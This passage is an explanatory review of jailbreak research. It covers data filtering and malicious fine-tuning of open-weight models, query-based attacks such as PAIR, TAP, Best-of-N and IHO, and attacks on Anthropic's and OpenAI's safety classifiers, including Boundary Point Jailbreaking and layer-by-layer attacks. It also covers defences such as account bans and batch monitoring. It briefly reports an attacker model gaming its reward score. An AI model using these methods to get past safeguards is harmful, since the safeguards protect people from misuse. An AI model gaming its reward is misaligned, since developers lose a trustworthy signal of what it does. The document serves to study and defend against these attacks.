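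An attacker who fine-tunes away a refusal needs only enough data to bring back abilities the model already has. If the relevant facts were filtered out of the training data, the attacker must find them and teach them to the model. Exact gradients don't help to obtain facts that are in neither the weights nor the attacker's data. Filtering still has limits as a protection, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, and a better-funded attacker could use more.

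A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, because it keeps the general reading and reasoning skills that filtering is meant to preserve. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could draw on such material when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. Adding circuit breaking (listed as representation rerouting in the table above) helped, because it trains a model so that harmful material produces scrambled internal activity. But fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, and none of the defences they tested survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

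These experiments used models about 400 times smaller than the largest open-weight models of 2026, and they measured a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They provide the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive open release, but only for harms that depend on facts the attacker doesn't have.

### The Kimi K3.1 Pro case

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a similar approach on a much larger model in October 2026. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. During this training, Moonshot noticed the model steadily improving at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and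 kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect by training one version without the cuts. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model must get the program to run code of its choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

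| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved well over twice as many as Kimi K3. The model therefore kept most of the gain from the extra training without the material that Moonshot had blamed for it. Maier considers the effect real but modest.

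Filtering did less here than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably for two reasons. Moonshot removed the material only from the later training, so what K3 had already learned about security stayed in the weights. Hacking also relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Separating facts about particular viruses from the rest of biology is easier than separating the ability to exploit a program from the ability to understand it. The published comparison doesn't show which reason matters more.

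An attacker could fine-tune K3.1 Pro after its release on security material, which is widely available because defenders need it too. Some attackers may not need to alter such a model. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, a US government centre for testing AI, evaluated Kimi K3, and NIST reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. K3 was limited by its skill. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

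### Worst-case fine-tuning

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, its behaviour at release is weak evidence of how dangerous it could become. Developers can estimate that danger by attacking the model themselves before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. It removes refusals and also tries to teach the model new skills.

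For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating a threat, and let it browse the web, which can supply facts that the weights lack. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which it has to break into a practice system to find hidden text.

The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. It might be slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests another open-weight model already matched or came close to gpt-oss-120b. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

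The study deserves some weight because OpenAI used its own training systems, which few attackers could match in 2025. If its specialists could not bring the model up to the "High" level, an ordinary attacker probably could not have either. But the test shows only what one team achieved with the methods it tried, and OpenAI had an interest in the outcome.

Another weakness of comparing a model with others already available is that a series of releases could each pass the comparison by adding only a little, but together greatly increase what anyone can download. Moonshot used a similar standard for K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

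Worst-case results also go out of date. The gpt-oss weights have not changed since August 2025, but an attacker can now fine-tune them on answers from much stronger models or connect them to better tools. To know the worst case for an open-weight model, a developer has to estimate what attackers will be able to do with it for as long as people keep copies.

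## Attacks that use only queries, and how many they need

A customer attacking a hosted model can learn only from its replies. The number of queries they need depends partly on what each reply reveals, as it did with image classifiers, but with language models it depends even more on how the attacker chooses what to send. A search that changes random tokens may take thousands of queries, while using another language model to write readable attacks may take about twenty.

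### Searching with probabilities

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) showed that score access is enough for a simple random search. The method resembles Square Attack, which the three had also helped to create. The attacker puts a harmful request into a hand-written template and adds a suffix of 25 tokens. Each query changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix. The attacker keeps the change if the reply shows a higher probability that the model will begin its answer with a chosen agreeing word. A run can take up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts.

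The attack's success depends heavily on the template and suffix it starts with. On Llama 2 7B, the template alone worked on none of 50 harmful requests, and adding random search raised this to 50%. Starting the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. With such a start, most requests needed fewer than 200 steps on the three small open models that the team tracked, though this count excludes the queries used to find the first suffix. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed completely and random search barely helped. A template rewritten for GPT-4o reached 72% by itself and 100% with random search, so the manual rewriting contributed more than the automated search.

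*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic et al., 2024) keeps more of GCG. Its attack, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), uses a separate open model to shortlist token swaps, so it does not need the target's weights. In each round, the attacker takes the best suffix so far, makes 8,192 versions with one token changed, and ranks them by their loss on the open model. The attacker sends only the best 32 to the target and uses the target's probabilities to decide which to keep.

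GCQ made GPT-3.5 Turbo output exact harmful sentences, which is harder than getting it to answer a request in its own words. It succeeded for 86% of 574 sentences, at a cost of at most 20 cents each. Success again depended on the starting suffix. Filling the suffix with copies of the wanted sentence solved 28% of the cases before any search. GCQ solved only 2 of the 20 cases tried from random suffixes. OpenAI changed its interface in March 2024, which makes the attack much more expensive.

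Hayase and colleagues also tested a version of their attack without the open model. It tries one random token swap at each position, picks the position where the swap helped most, and tries more random tokens there. On Vicuna 7B, it outperformed the original GCG by about 30% without using gradients. Combining the same improvement with gradients halved the number of loss measurements that GCG needed. Gradients therefore saved roughly a third of the queries, a much smaller advantage than they give in attacks on images.

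Classifiers that return scores can also be attacked with this kind of search. OpenAI's moderation service returned a score for each category of harm, and the attacker tried to lower the total. After scoring 320 texts per string, the attacker got 91.4% of the harmful strings past the service with 20-token suffixes, although about a third would have passed without a suffix. A universal suffix got 99.2% of 554 new strings past the service, but finding it required scoring 64,000 texts.

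### Attacks written by a language model

An attacker who sees only text has a harder time with random suffixes, because refusals look much alike and give little sign of progress. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a second language model to write the attacks. Its method, PAIR, gives this attacker model the goal and some general advice on persuasion, and the model writes a prompt. The target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker model then reads the prompt, answer and score, writes down what it should improve, and tries again. Its weights don't change, so whatever it learns about the target is in the conversation.

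Chao and colleagues ran PAIR in 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. It succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna 13B, averaging 10 queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56% in the same test, with about 256,000 queries. PAIR also succeeded on 48% of requests against GPT-4, but on 4% against Llama 2 7B and none against Claude 2.1.

The averages leave out the failures. Against GPT-4, PAIR's successes took 23.7 queries on average, while each failure could use all 90. If every failure did, PAIR spent about 121 queries for each jailbreak it found:

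(48 × 23.7 + 52 × 90) / 48 ≈ 121

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which adds a wider search. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards those that have strayed from the original request, and the attacker sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the answers and keeps at most ten prompts for the next round. The search stops at the first success or after ten rounds.

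Mehrotra and colleagues tested their method by removing one part at a time. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full method succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. With only one variation per prompt, it succeeded on 48% with 33.1 queries. Without discarding off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% with 55.4 queries. Screening prompts with another model before sending them can therefore avoid many queries to the target.

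Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% of requests with 16.2 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 78% with 40.3 queries. Adding Llama Guard, a classifier that screens the answers, did not lower TAP's success rate but roughly tripled the queries it needed, to 50. Like PAIR, TAP did badly against Llama 2 7B, succeeding on only 4% of requests, compared with 54% for GCG.

### Training the attacker

An attacker can also train the model that writes the prompts, as Nasr and colleagues did with reinforcement learning. For each sample, their attacker model held 32 separate sessions with the target, each with five attempts, and received the target's output and a score after every attempt. Training then made the approaches from the better sessions more likely. This method takes 160 queries per sample before the first update to the attacker model's weights, and the model can learn to exploit the score. In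 one case, it raised its score by repeating a string many times, without exposing any real weakness in the defence.

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, tried to get more from each reply. Their method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in gradually. The model proposes short prompts for each harmful request, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers between 0 and 1. The trainer pairs prompts that scored well with prompts that scored badly and minimises the average of this loss over the pairs:

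L = −log σ( β [ log(π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻)) ] )

Here p⁺ is the better prompt and p⁻ the worse one, π is the probability the attacker model now gives a prompt, and π₀ is the probability it gave that prompt before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better prompt gains probability relative to the worse one, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. The formula doesn't require the target's gradients or probabilities, and the trainer can reuse each pair many times without another query. After each cycle, the improved attacker model proposes new prompts.

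Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on 60 requests and tested it on 40 others. They allowed IHO and most rival attacks 512 replies from the target per request. On undefended models, IHO matched or beat the strongest rival on the training requests. It also did considerably better than earlier attacks against GLM-5.3-flash, a recent hosted model with an undisclosed detector in front of it, even though nobody adapted the attack to the detector. Once trained, the attacker model can write prompts for new requests and other targets, so the same training can serve many attacks.

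People who checked the answers found that automated judges overestimated success rates by up to 213%, enough to make a true rate of 20% appear as about 63%. This casts doubt on the success rates of many older attacks, most of which relied on a single automated judge. IHO still did considerably better than its strongest rival when people judged the answers.

*ECHO* (2026) uses a judge to guide a search, without an attacker model. The judge is a small model trained on almost 30,000 replies to past jailbreak attempts to predict how harmful a reply is. The search looks for prompts whose actual replies score highly, whereas GCG rewards an agreeing opening. It succeeded on 75% to 89% of requests against five open-weight models, and no rival method exceeded 65%. Score access is therefore less of an advantage if the attacker has a good way of grading text.

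### Best-of-N sampling

An attacker can succeed without using the replies to improve the next try. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took a harmful request, scrambled some letters, changed capitals at random and altered a few characters, leaving it readable. If the target refused, they made new random changes to the original request and tried again. With up to 10,000 tries per request, this worked on 89% of 159 requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% for a single try with the unaltered request against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

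Part of this success comes from the randomness of the replies, but the changes to the text matter more. On three leading models, sending 500 altered versions of a request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as sending the plain request 500 times. The success doesn't seem to depend on any particular alteration. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

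The success rate (ASR) grew with the number of tries N roughly according to a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b depend on the model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.892 and 0.248, so increasing N by a factor of 100 reduced the negative logarithm by a factor of about 3.6. This gives b = log 3.6 / log 100, or about 0.28, and a is about 3.2. The other predictions in the table come from the curve through these two points.

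| Tries per request | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 62% | – |
| 6,000 | 75% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 88% | – |
| 3 million | 95% | – |

Progress slows because the requests differ in difficulty. A request that succeeds with probability p per try takes about 1/p tries on average, so the easy ones tend to succeed early and the harder ones remain. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) calls it well established that averaging many different success rates can produce a power law.

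The law's forecasts were fairly accurate over a modest range. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate on text after 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. On some other models, the measured success rate levelled off because an automated judge wrongly counted some replies as harmful, which ended the attacks on those requests early.

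Longer forecasts are much less reliable. *Escaping Alignment* disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law even within the measured range. Other researchers had reported that the remaining failures start to fall exponentially at large N, which the paper attributes to small test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once N is well above the number of tries that request needs, almost no failures remain. Such a curve describes the test set and is little guide to harder requests outside it. The law also doesn't apply to a request that the target will never answer.

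The tries must also differ, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this requires randomness in the prompt or the target. If an attacker sends a fixed prompt to a target that always gives the same reply, 10,000 queries amount to one attempt. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of tries, N, which gives a value close to 1 when the tries differ.

### Why a few dozen queries can be enough

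*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) treats an attack as sampling from a model that proposes prompts. The number of queries needed depends on α, the probability that a single proposal works. If α is 5%, 45 independent proposals give a 90% chance of at least one success, but if α is one in a million, reaching the same chance takes 2.3 million. A good source of proposals is therefore more important than detailed feedback for an attacker with few queries.

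Language models are good sources of attack prompts because their training text is full of people persuading, pretending and making excuses. The target learned from similar text, so what tends to persuade people may also work on it. PAIR's results fit this explanation, since its successes most often came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, before the attacker model had learned much about the target. Role-playing prompts accounted for 82 of its 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna. The attacker model's abilities also matter, since TAP's universal prompt injections worked far less often when Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini. But a larger model is not always a better attacker. GPT-3.5 did worse in PAIR than the smaller Mixtral, possibly because its safety training made it less useful for writing attacks.

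Persuasion fails when α is close to zero, as it was for PAIR and TAP against Llama 2. Random search using the model's output probabilities still got Llama 2 to comply with every request tested. Training a model to refuse persuasive language may leave it open to strings that no person would write, though an attacker needs many more queries to find them.

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, increase α by preparing the proposals on an open model. They found that different models largely agree on which prompts to refuse, with rank correlations often near 0.90. Their attack, TriageFuzz, is a form of fuzzing, which means testing a program with many altered inputs to find faults. It uses an open model's internal states to estimate which words lead to refusal, rewrites only those parts and favours the drafts that seem least likely to be refused. Within 25 queries,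 it succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4o and 94% against GPT-3.5. The query count is small partly because the attack also relies on white-box access to the open model, and both targets are old.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues gave the strongest evidence that published defences do not stop such attacks. Against each of twelve defences, they chose the attack they expected to work best and ran it with plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the success rates originally reported were mostly near zero. Two of the defences depend on secrets and need separate consideration.

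Their reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Meta-SecAlign, where a fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2%, their evolutionary search reached 96%. The search keeps a varied collection of past prompts and shows some of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the target's outputs and a critic model's scores from 1 to 10. Gemini then writes new versions. The search could use up to 800 queries for each of 80 test cases, in which an injected instruction tries to make an agent do something harmful.

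The table shows the search's results against two models, without a defence and with six of the twelve defences. The numbers in brackets are the median number of queries to the first success, excluding cases that never succeeded. The first two defences change the prompt, and the other four are filters.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (13) | 75% (58) |
| Spotlighting | 99% (14) | 47% (73.5) |
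| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% (14) | 69% (38) |
| Protect AI | 90% (30) | 81% (81) |
| PromptGuard | 94% (21) | 75% (45) |
| Model Armor | 90% (22) | 56% (76) |
| PIGuard | 71% (46) | 49% (82) |

The choice of model often mattered more than the defence. GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with five of the six defences. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Access to each filter's confidence score, as well as its decision, helped the attacker against the filters. An ordinary customer may not have access to those scores.

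RPO was the only defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked with gradients. GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The reward in reinforcement learning included the probability that the target assigned to the wanted answer, so the result is weaker evidence about text-only attackers than it seems. It shows that probabilities were as useful as gradients against one weak defence, though a large difference could hardly have appeared with both success rates so close to 100%.

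In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The human result pools many participants, often hundreds, who were competing for $20,000 in prizes, whereas the search ran only once per scenario. The gap between the search and a skilled individual was much smaller. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

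Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, but did not try to measure how efficiently. They allowed large budgets and used different benchmarks for different defences. They also left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted material. An injected instruction cannot change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. However, these agents can handle only a limited range of tasks.

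### Comparing the budgets

The next table compares the methods. It marks targets from before 2025 as history because attack success rates against them are weak evidence about current models. The 2025 targets are also no longer the newest models.

| Method | Feedback | Target | Success | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, for comparison | Gradients | Vicuna 13B (history) | 56% | 256,000 |
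| Random search with a prepared suffix | Probabilities | Llama 2 7B (history) | 100% | Mostly under 200, up to 10,000 per run |
| GCQ without an open model | Scores | OpenAI moderation service (history) | 91% | 320 |
| PAIR | Text | GPT-4 (history) | 48% | 23.7 per success, at most 90 |
| TAP | Text | GPT-4o (history) | 94% | 16.2 on average |
| Best-of-N | Text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (history) | 41% | Up to 100 |
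| Best-of-N | Text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (history) | 78% | Up to 10,000 |
| TriageFuzz (2026) | Text, plus an open model's internals | GPT-4o (history) | 84% | Up to 25 |
| Evolutionary search (2025) | Text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 13 (median) |
| Evolutionary search (2025) | Text | GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 58 (median) |
| IHO (2026) | Text | GLM-5.3-flash with a detector | Well above earlier attacks | Up to 512, plus training |

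The rows differ in their requests, judges and definitions of success, and the evolutionary search attacked agents through prompt injection instead of asking for harmful information. Differences of a few points or a few queries are therefore not meaningful, but the differences between tens, hundreds and hundreds of thousands of queries are too large to come from the choice of benchmark.

Attacks that need few queries are also harder to detect. A provider can easily spot ten thousand scrambled copies of one request, but twenty differently worded prompts could look like an ordinary customer's use in an afternoon. Limits on suspicious accounts therefore protect better against long searches than against attacks that use a few well-written prompts.

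## Attacks on classifiers that answer only yes or no

A provider can force attackers into long searches by revealing as little as possible. If a classifier only blocks a request or lets it through, an attacker cannot tell a hopeless attempt from one that nearly worked. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5, and two versions of an attack score 0.99 and 0.60. An attacker who can see the scores keeps the second version and refines it, but one who sees only the decision gets the same refusal for both.

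A yes-or-no reply carries a full bit of information only if both answers are equally likely. If a query gets through with probability p, a reply carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is one half, but only about 0.00002 when p is one in a million. At that rate an attacker needs about 47,000 queries to learn as much as one evenly balanced query would reveal.

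The Boundary Attack on images avoids this problem by starting from a misclassified picture and measuring progress by the distance to the original. A harmful question has no obvious starting point like this. Until recently, automated attacks on the strongest yes-or-no classifiers failed.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented safeguards of this type are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, two language models that screen another model's inputs and outputs. Sharma and colleagues translated and reworded the synthetic training examples and applied known jailbreaks to them, to teach the classifiers to recognise disguised requests. They also added harmless queries to reduce false alarms.

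Anthropic held two large tests with human attackers in 2024 and 2025. The first was a bounty programme with prizes of up to $15,000. Its 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. One report seemed to succeed only because a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had intervened. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Compared with the unguarded model, an improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing.

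The second test, a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, produced the often-quoted figures of 3,700 hours and one universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's 2025 post on the classifiers, 339 people took part and sent more than 300,000 messages, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Four participants then got all eight answers, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. Successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. The conditions helped the attackers, because they got automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

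Besides having the model disguise its answers, attackers got past the original design by scattering pieces of a request through a harmless document, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports. The successor judges question and answer together to counter both methods. In its final form, a probe checks every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

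z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The probe takes almost no extra computation to run, because the main model has already computed the activations. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

Anthropic's bounty programme tested four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

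| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Extra computing (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The savings in computing are clear, but testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the designs with confidence. At the first design's rate, they would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The third design was also less safe than the table suggests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

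### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated attack that needs only the classifier's yes-or-no answer to each query. BPJ searches for a prefix, text that stops the classifier from flagging whatever harmful request follows it. Nearly every early candidate fails on the real request, so the attack needs another way to compare prefixes.

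The attack first makes the task easier by replacing part of the harmful text with meaningless characters. The classifier blocks the fully readable request and passes one that is entirely noise, along with some versions in between. The search starts with noisy versions and removes the noise gradually as the prefixes improve.

Even then, most test cases are uninformative because the classifier either blocks them with every candidate prefix or passes them with every one. The attack therefore keeps only the cases that pass with some candidates and not with others, which Davies and colleagues call boundary points. If 1% of noisy requests can separate the current candidates, a random set of 50 has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no informative case, in which case all 50 queries are wasted. Davies and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the search, dropping the uninformative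 cases does not change how the candidates rank.

Davies and colleagues first tried BPJ on a simple classifier, a small OpenAI model given written instructions. The attack succeeded after 25,000 to 30,000 queries, about five times faster than a search that used the noisy requests without selecting boundary points. Random prefixes never succeeded. The finished prefixes look like gibberish, and a prefix developed on a single question also worked on many others. The researchers leave open why this happens.

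Developing a universal jailbreak with BPJ took 660,000 queries and $330 for the classifiers around Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 800,000 queries and $210 for the input classifier that guards OpenAI's GPT-5. A standard GCG run against far weaker safeguards makes fewer evaluations, so these totals are about 2.6 and 3.1 times as many, but a BPJ attacker needs the provider to answer every query.

Davies and colleagues then asked new, long questions about biological misuse and scored the answers by how many specific technical details they contained. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%. With it, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 25.5%, or 39.9% counting only the best of 50 attempts at each question. Simple further prompting, such as asking again, raised these figures to 68% and 80.4%, so many of the missing details were probably due to how the main model answered rather than to the classifier. GPT-5 averaged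 75.6%, or 94.3% for the best of 50, but on a different set of questions. The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so a typical single attempt would score lower.

### What the attack depended on

BPJ ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. OpenAI said in 2025 that it switched off some mitigations and enforcement during UK AISI's tests so that the institute could examine individual parts of the system. The search set off so many flags that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access long before it ended. The low price therefore covers the queries but not the cost of getting around enforcement.

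The attack also dealt only with the classifiers. To get past the main model's own refusals, Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak that a person had found, so the complete attack was not fully automatic. Such jailbreaks are much easier to find than attacks on the classifiers.

Developing the method took months. Davies and colleagues withheld some details, and they watched experienced engineers try to build the attack from the public paper to confirm that doing so still required substantial research. UK AISI's blog post *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. BPJ shows that Anthropic's classifiers cannot be relied on to stop a capable team that can send enough queries. Anthropic intended them to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and BPJ does not show that those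 attackers can now get through.

Both companies reproduced the attack and developed measures against it. Anthropic's early experiments suggested three defenses that might help. One is to use probes, since a prefix that misleads a probe may be harder to find. Another is to train the classifier on successful BPJ prefixes. The third is to choose at random between two similar classifiers for each request. The same prefix could then pass once and fail the next time, so an attacker could not tell from a single reply whether a change to the prefix had helped. Davies and colleagues did not test BPJ on classifiers with highly random replies.

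Davies and colleagues attacked Anthropic's classifiers as they stood on 27 November 2025. Four days later, Anthropic began a trial of the successor, a probe-based design, on live traffic. The published BPJ scores therefore probably apply to the earlier design.

Anthropic later found that its deployed classifiers were still vulnerable to BPJ. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, got 135 prefixes from a single search against those classifiers. They tried the attack with 25 harmful biology requests on each of three Claude models, and 23 to 25 of the requests (92% to 100%) got past the latest classifier.

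Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each jailbreak damages the model's answers. Earlier attacks on the classifiers often had this side effect. In one test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of difficult science questions right, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. BPJ reduced the three guarded models' accuracy on harmless biology questions by less than 5%. Of the 27 other jailbreaks, the one closest to BPJ got past the classifier 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. A BPJ prefix leaves the question unchanged, which may be why the model can ignore the prefix and answer normally. Developers therefore cannot assume that a jailbreak will make the model less useful.

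People still find universal jailbreaks without such long searches. The Decoder reported in 2026 that UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop one against the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

### Which layer blocked the request?

A service with several safeguards can accidentally reveal more than a yes or no if its error messages show whether the input classifier, the main model or the output classifier stopped a request. An attacker can then work on one layer at a time. Suppose there are three layers, and a random attempt has a one in 100 chance of beating each one independently. Beating all three at once would take about a million attempts, but an attacker who can solve the layers separately and combine the solutions needs only about 300.

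In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a guarded system they built from open models. They set the classifiers so strictly that they refused 15% of harmless requests. PAP, an attack that rewords requests persuasively, never succeeded against this system on a set of clearly harmful requests. STACK used PAP on the main model and added a separate piece of text to defeat each classifier. The main model had to repeat the piece meant for the output classifier, which reads only the model's answer.

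STACK succeeded on 71% of the requests when the attacker could query the system and see which layer had blocked each one. This result came from the best of four finished attacks, which used up to 40 rewordings of each request. Under the researchers' settings, the search would have made at least 800,000 classifier checks if every run had reached its limit.

McKenzie and colleagues also prepared the classifier attacks on a substitute system, without querying the target during the search. This version succeeded on 33% of the requests, but it still tried up to 40 rewordings of each request on the target. To save time, the researchers also chose the best pieces of text by testing them on the target's separate classifiers. The attack therefore needed far fewer queries to the target, but still some. It would also have failed against output classifiers like Anthropic's, which check an answer while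 the model is still writing it. The text used to get past the output classifier worked only at the end of an answer, after such a classifier would have read the harmful part.

McKenzie and colleagues found that two deployed systems revealed which component had blocked a request. Claude Opus 4's programming interface stated it directly, and an attacker could work it out for GPT-5 by comparing several queries. The researchers recommend making all refusals look alike, for instance by having the main model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. They also recommend running the remaining checks even after one has failed, because a quick refusal reveals that an early layer was responsible. These changes take little work compared with building a stronger classifier, but they would not stop BPJ, because the attacker needs to know only that something blocked the request.

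### Bans, rate limits and monitoring

The number of queries is the most promising weakness of BPJ for defenders to exploit. Suppose a provider closes an account after L flagged queries. An attack that needs N queries, a share f of which the classifier flags, then takes about

accounts = N · f / L

For the attack on Anthropic's classifiers, N is 660,000. Davies and colleagues do not give the share of flagged queries, so any value of f is an assumption. One half is plausible because the search favours cases that some candidates pass and others fail. With f = 0.5 and L = 1,000, the attacker would need 330 accounts.

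| Assumed share flagged | Limit of 1,000 flags | Limit of 100 flags | Limit of 10 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 accounts | 660 | 6,600 |
| 50% | 330 accounts | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| 90% | 594 accounts | 5,940 | 59,400 |

An organised group could probably open 330 accounts, but 33,000 would be hard to hide, so the limit on flags per account matters more than the uncertain share of flagged queries. A limit of 1,000 is also much looser than most customers need. If a classifier flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a typical customer would reach 10 flags after about 20,000 queries and 1,000 after about two million.

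Some honest customers trigger many more flags than others, however. A toxicologist may trigger dozens in a week, and a large business may trigger many because it sends millions of queries a month. Providers could adjust for the business's volume by measuring the share of an account's queries that are flagged instead of the total number of flags. An attacker could lower that share by adding harmless queries, but hiding 330,000 flags at the ordinary rate of 0.05% would take 660 million queries. At BPJ's cost per query, that would come to $330,000 instead of $330. Expert users would still need human review or a separate arrangement.

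Rate limits are less effective on their own. At 1,000 queries a day per account, the search would take one account 660 days, but 330 accounts could finish it in two days. A limit low enough to stop 330 accounts would also restrict many ordinary businesses.

Davies and colleagues recommend "batch-level monitoring", which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately. It could catch an attacker who spreads a search over hundreds of accounts, because the queries would still contain similar prefixes and damaged copies of the same harmful text. However, the provider would have to compare traffic from different customers, and an attacker could respond by varying the text. Existing research often covers the easier case in which all the queries come from one user. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard,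 which detects attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions by connecting related queries in a graph. Its tests build each graph from a single user's session, so they do not show whether the method would detect an attack divided among accounts.

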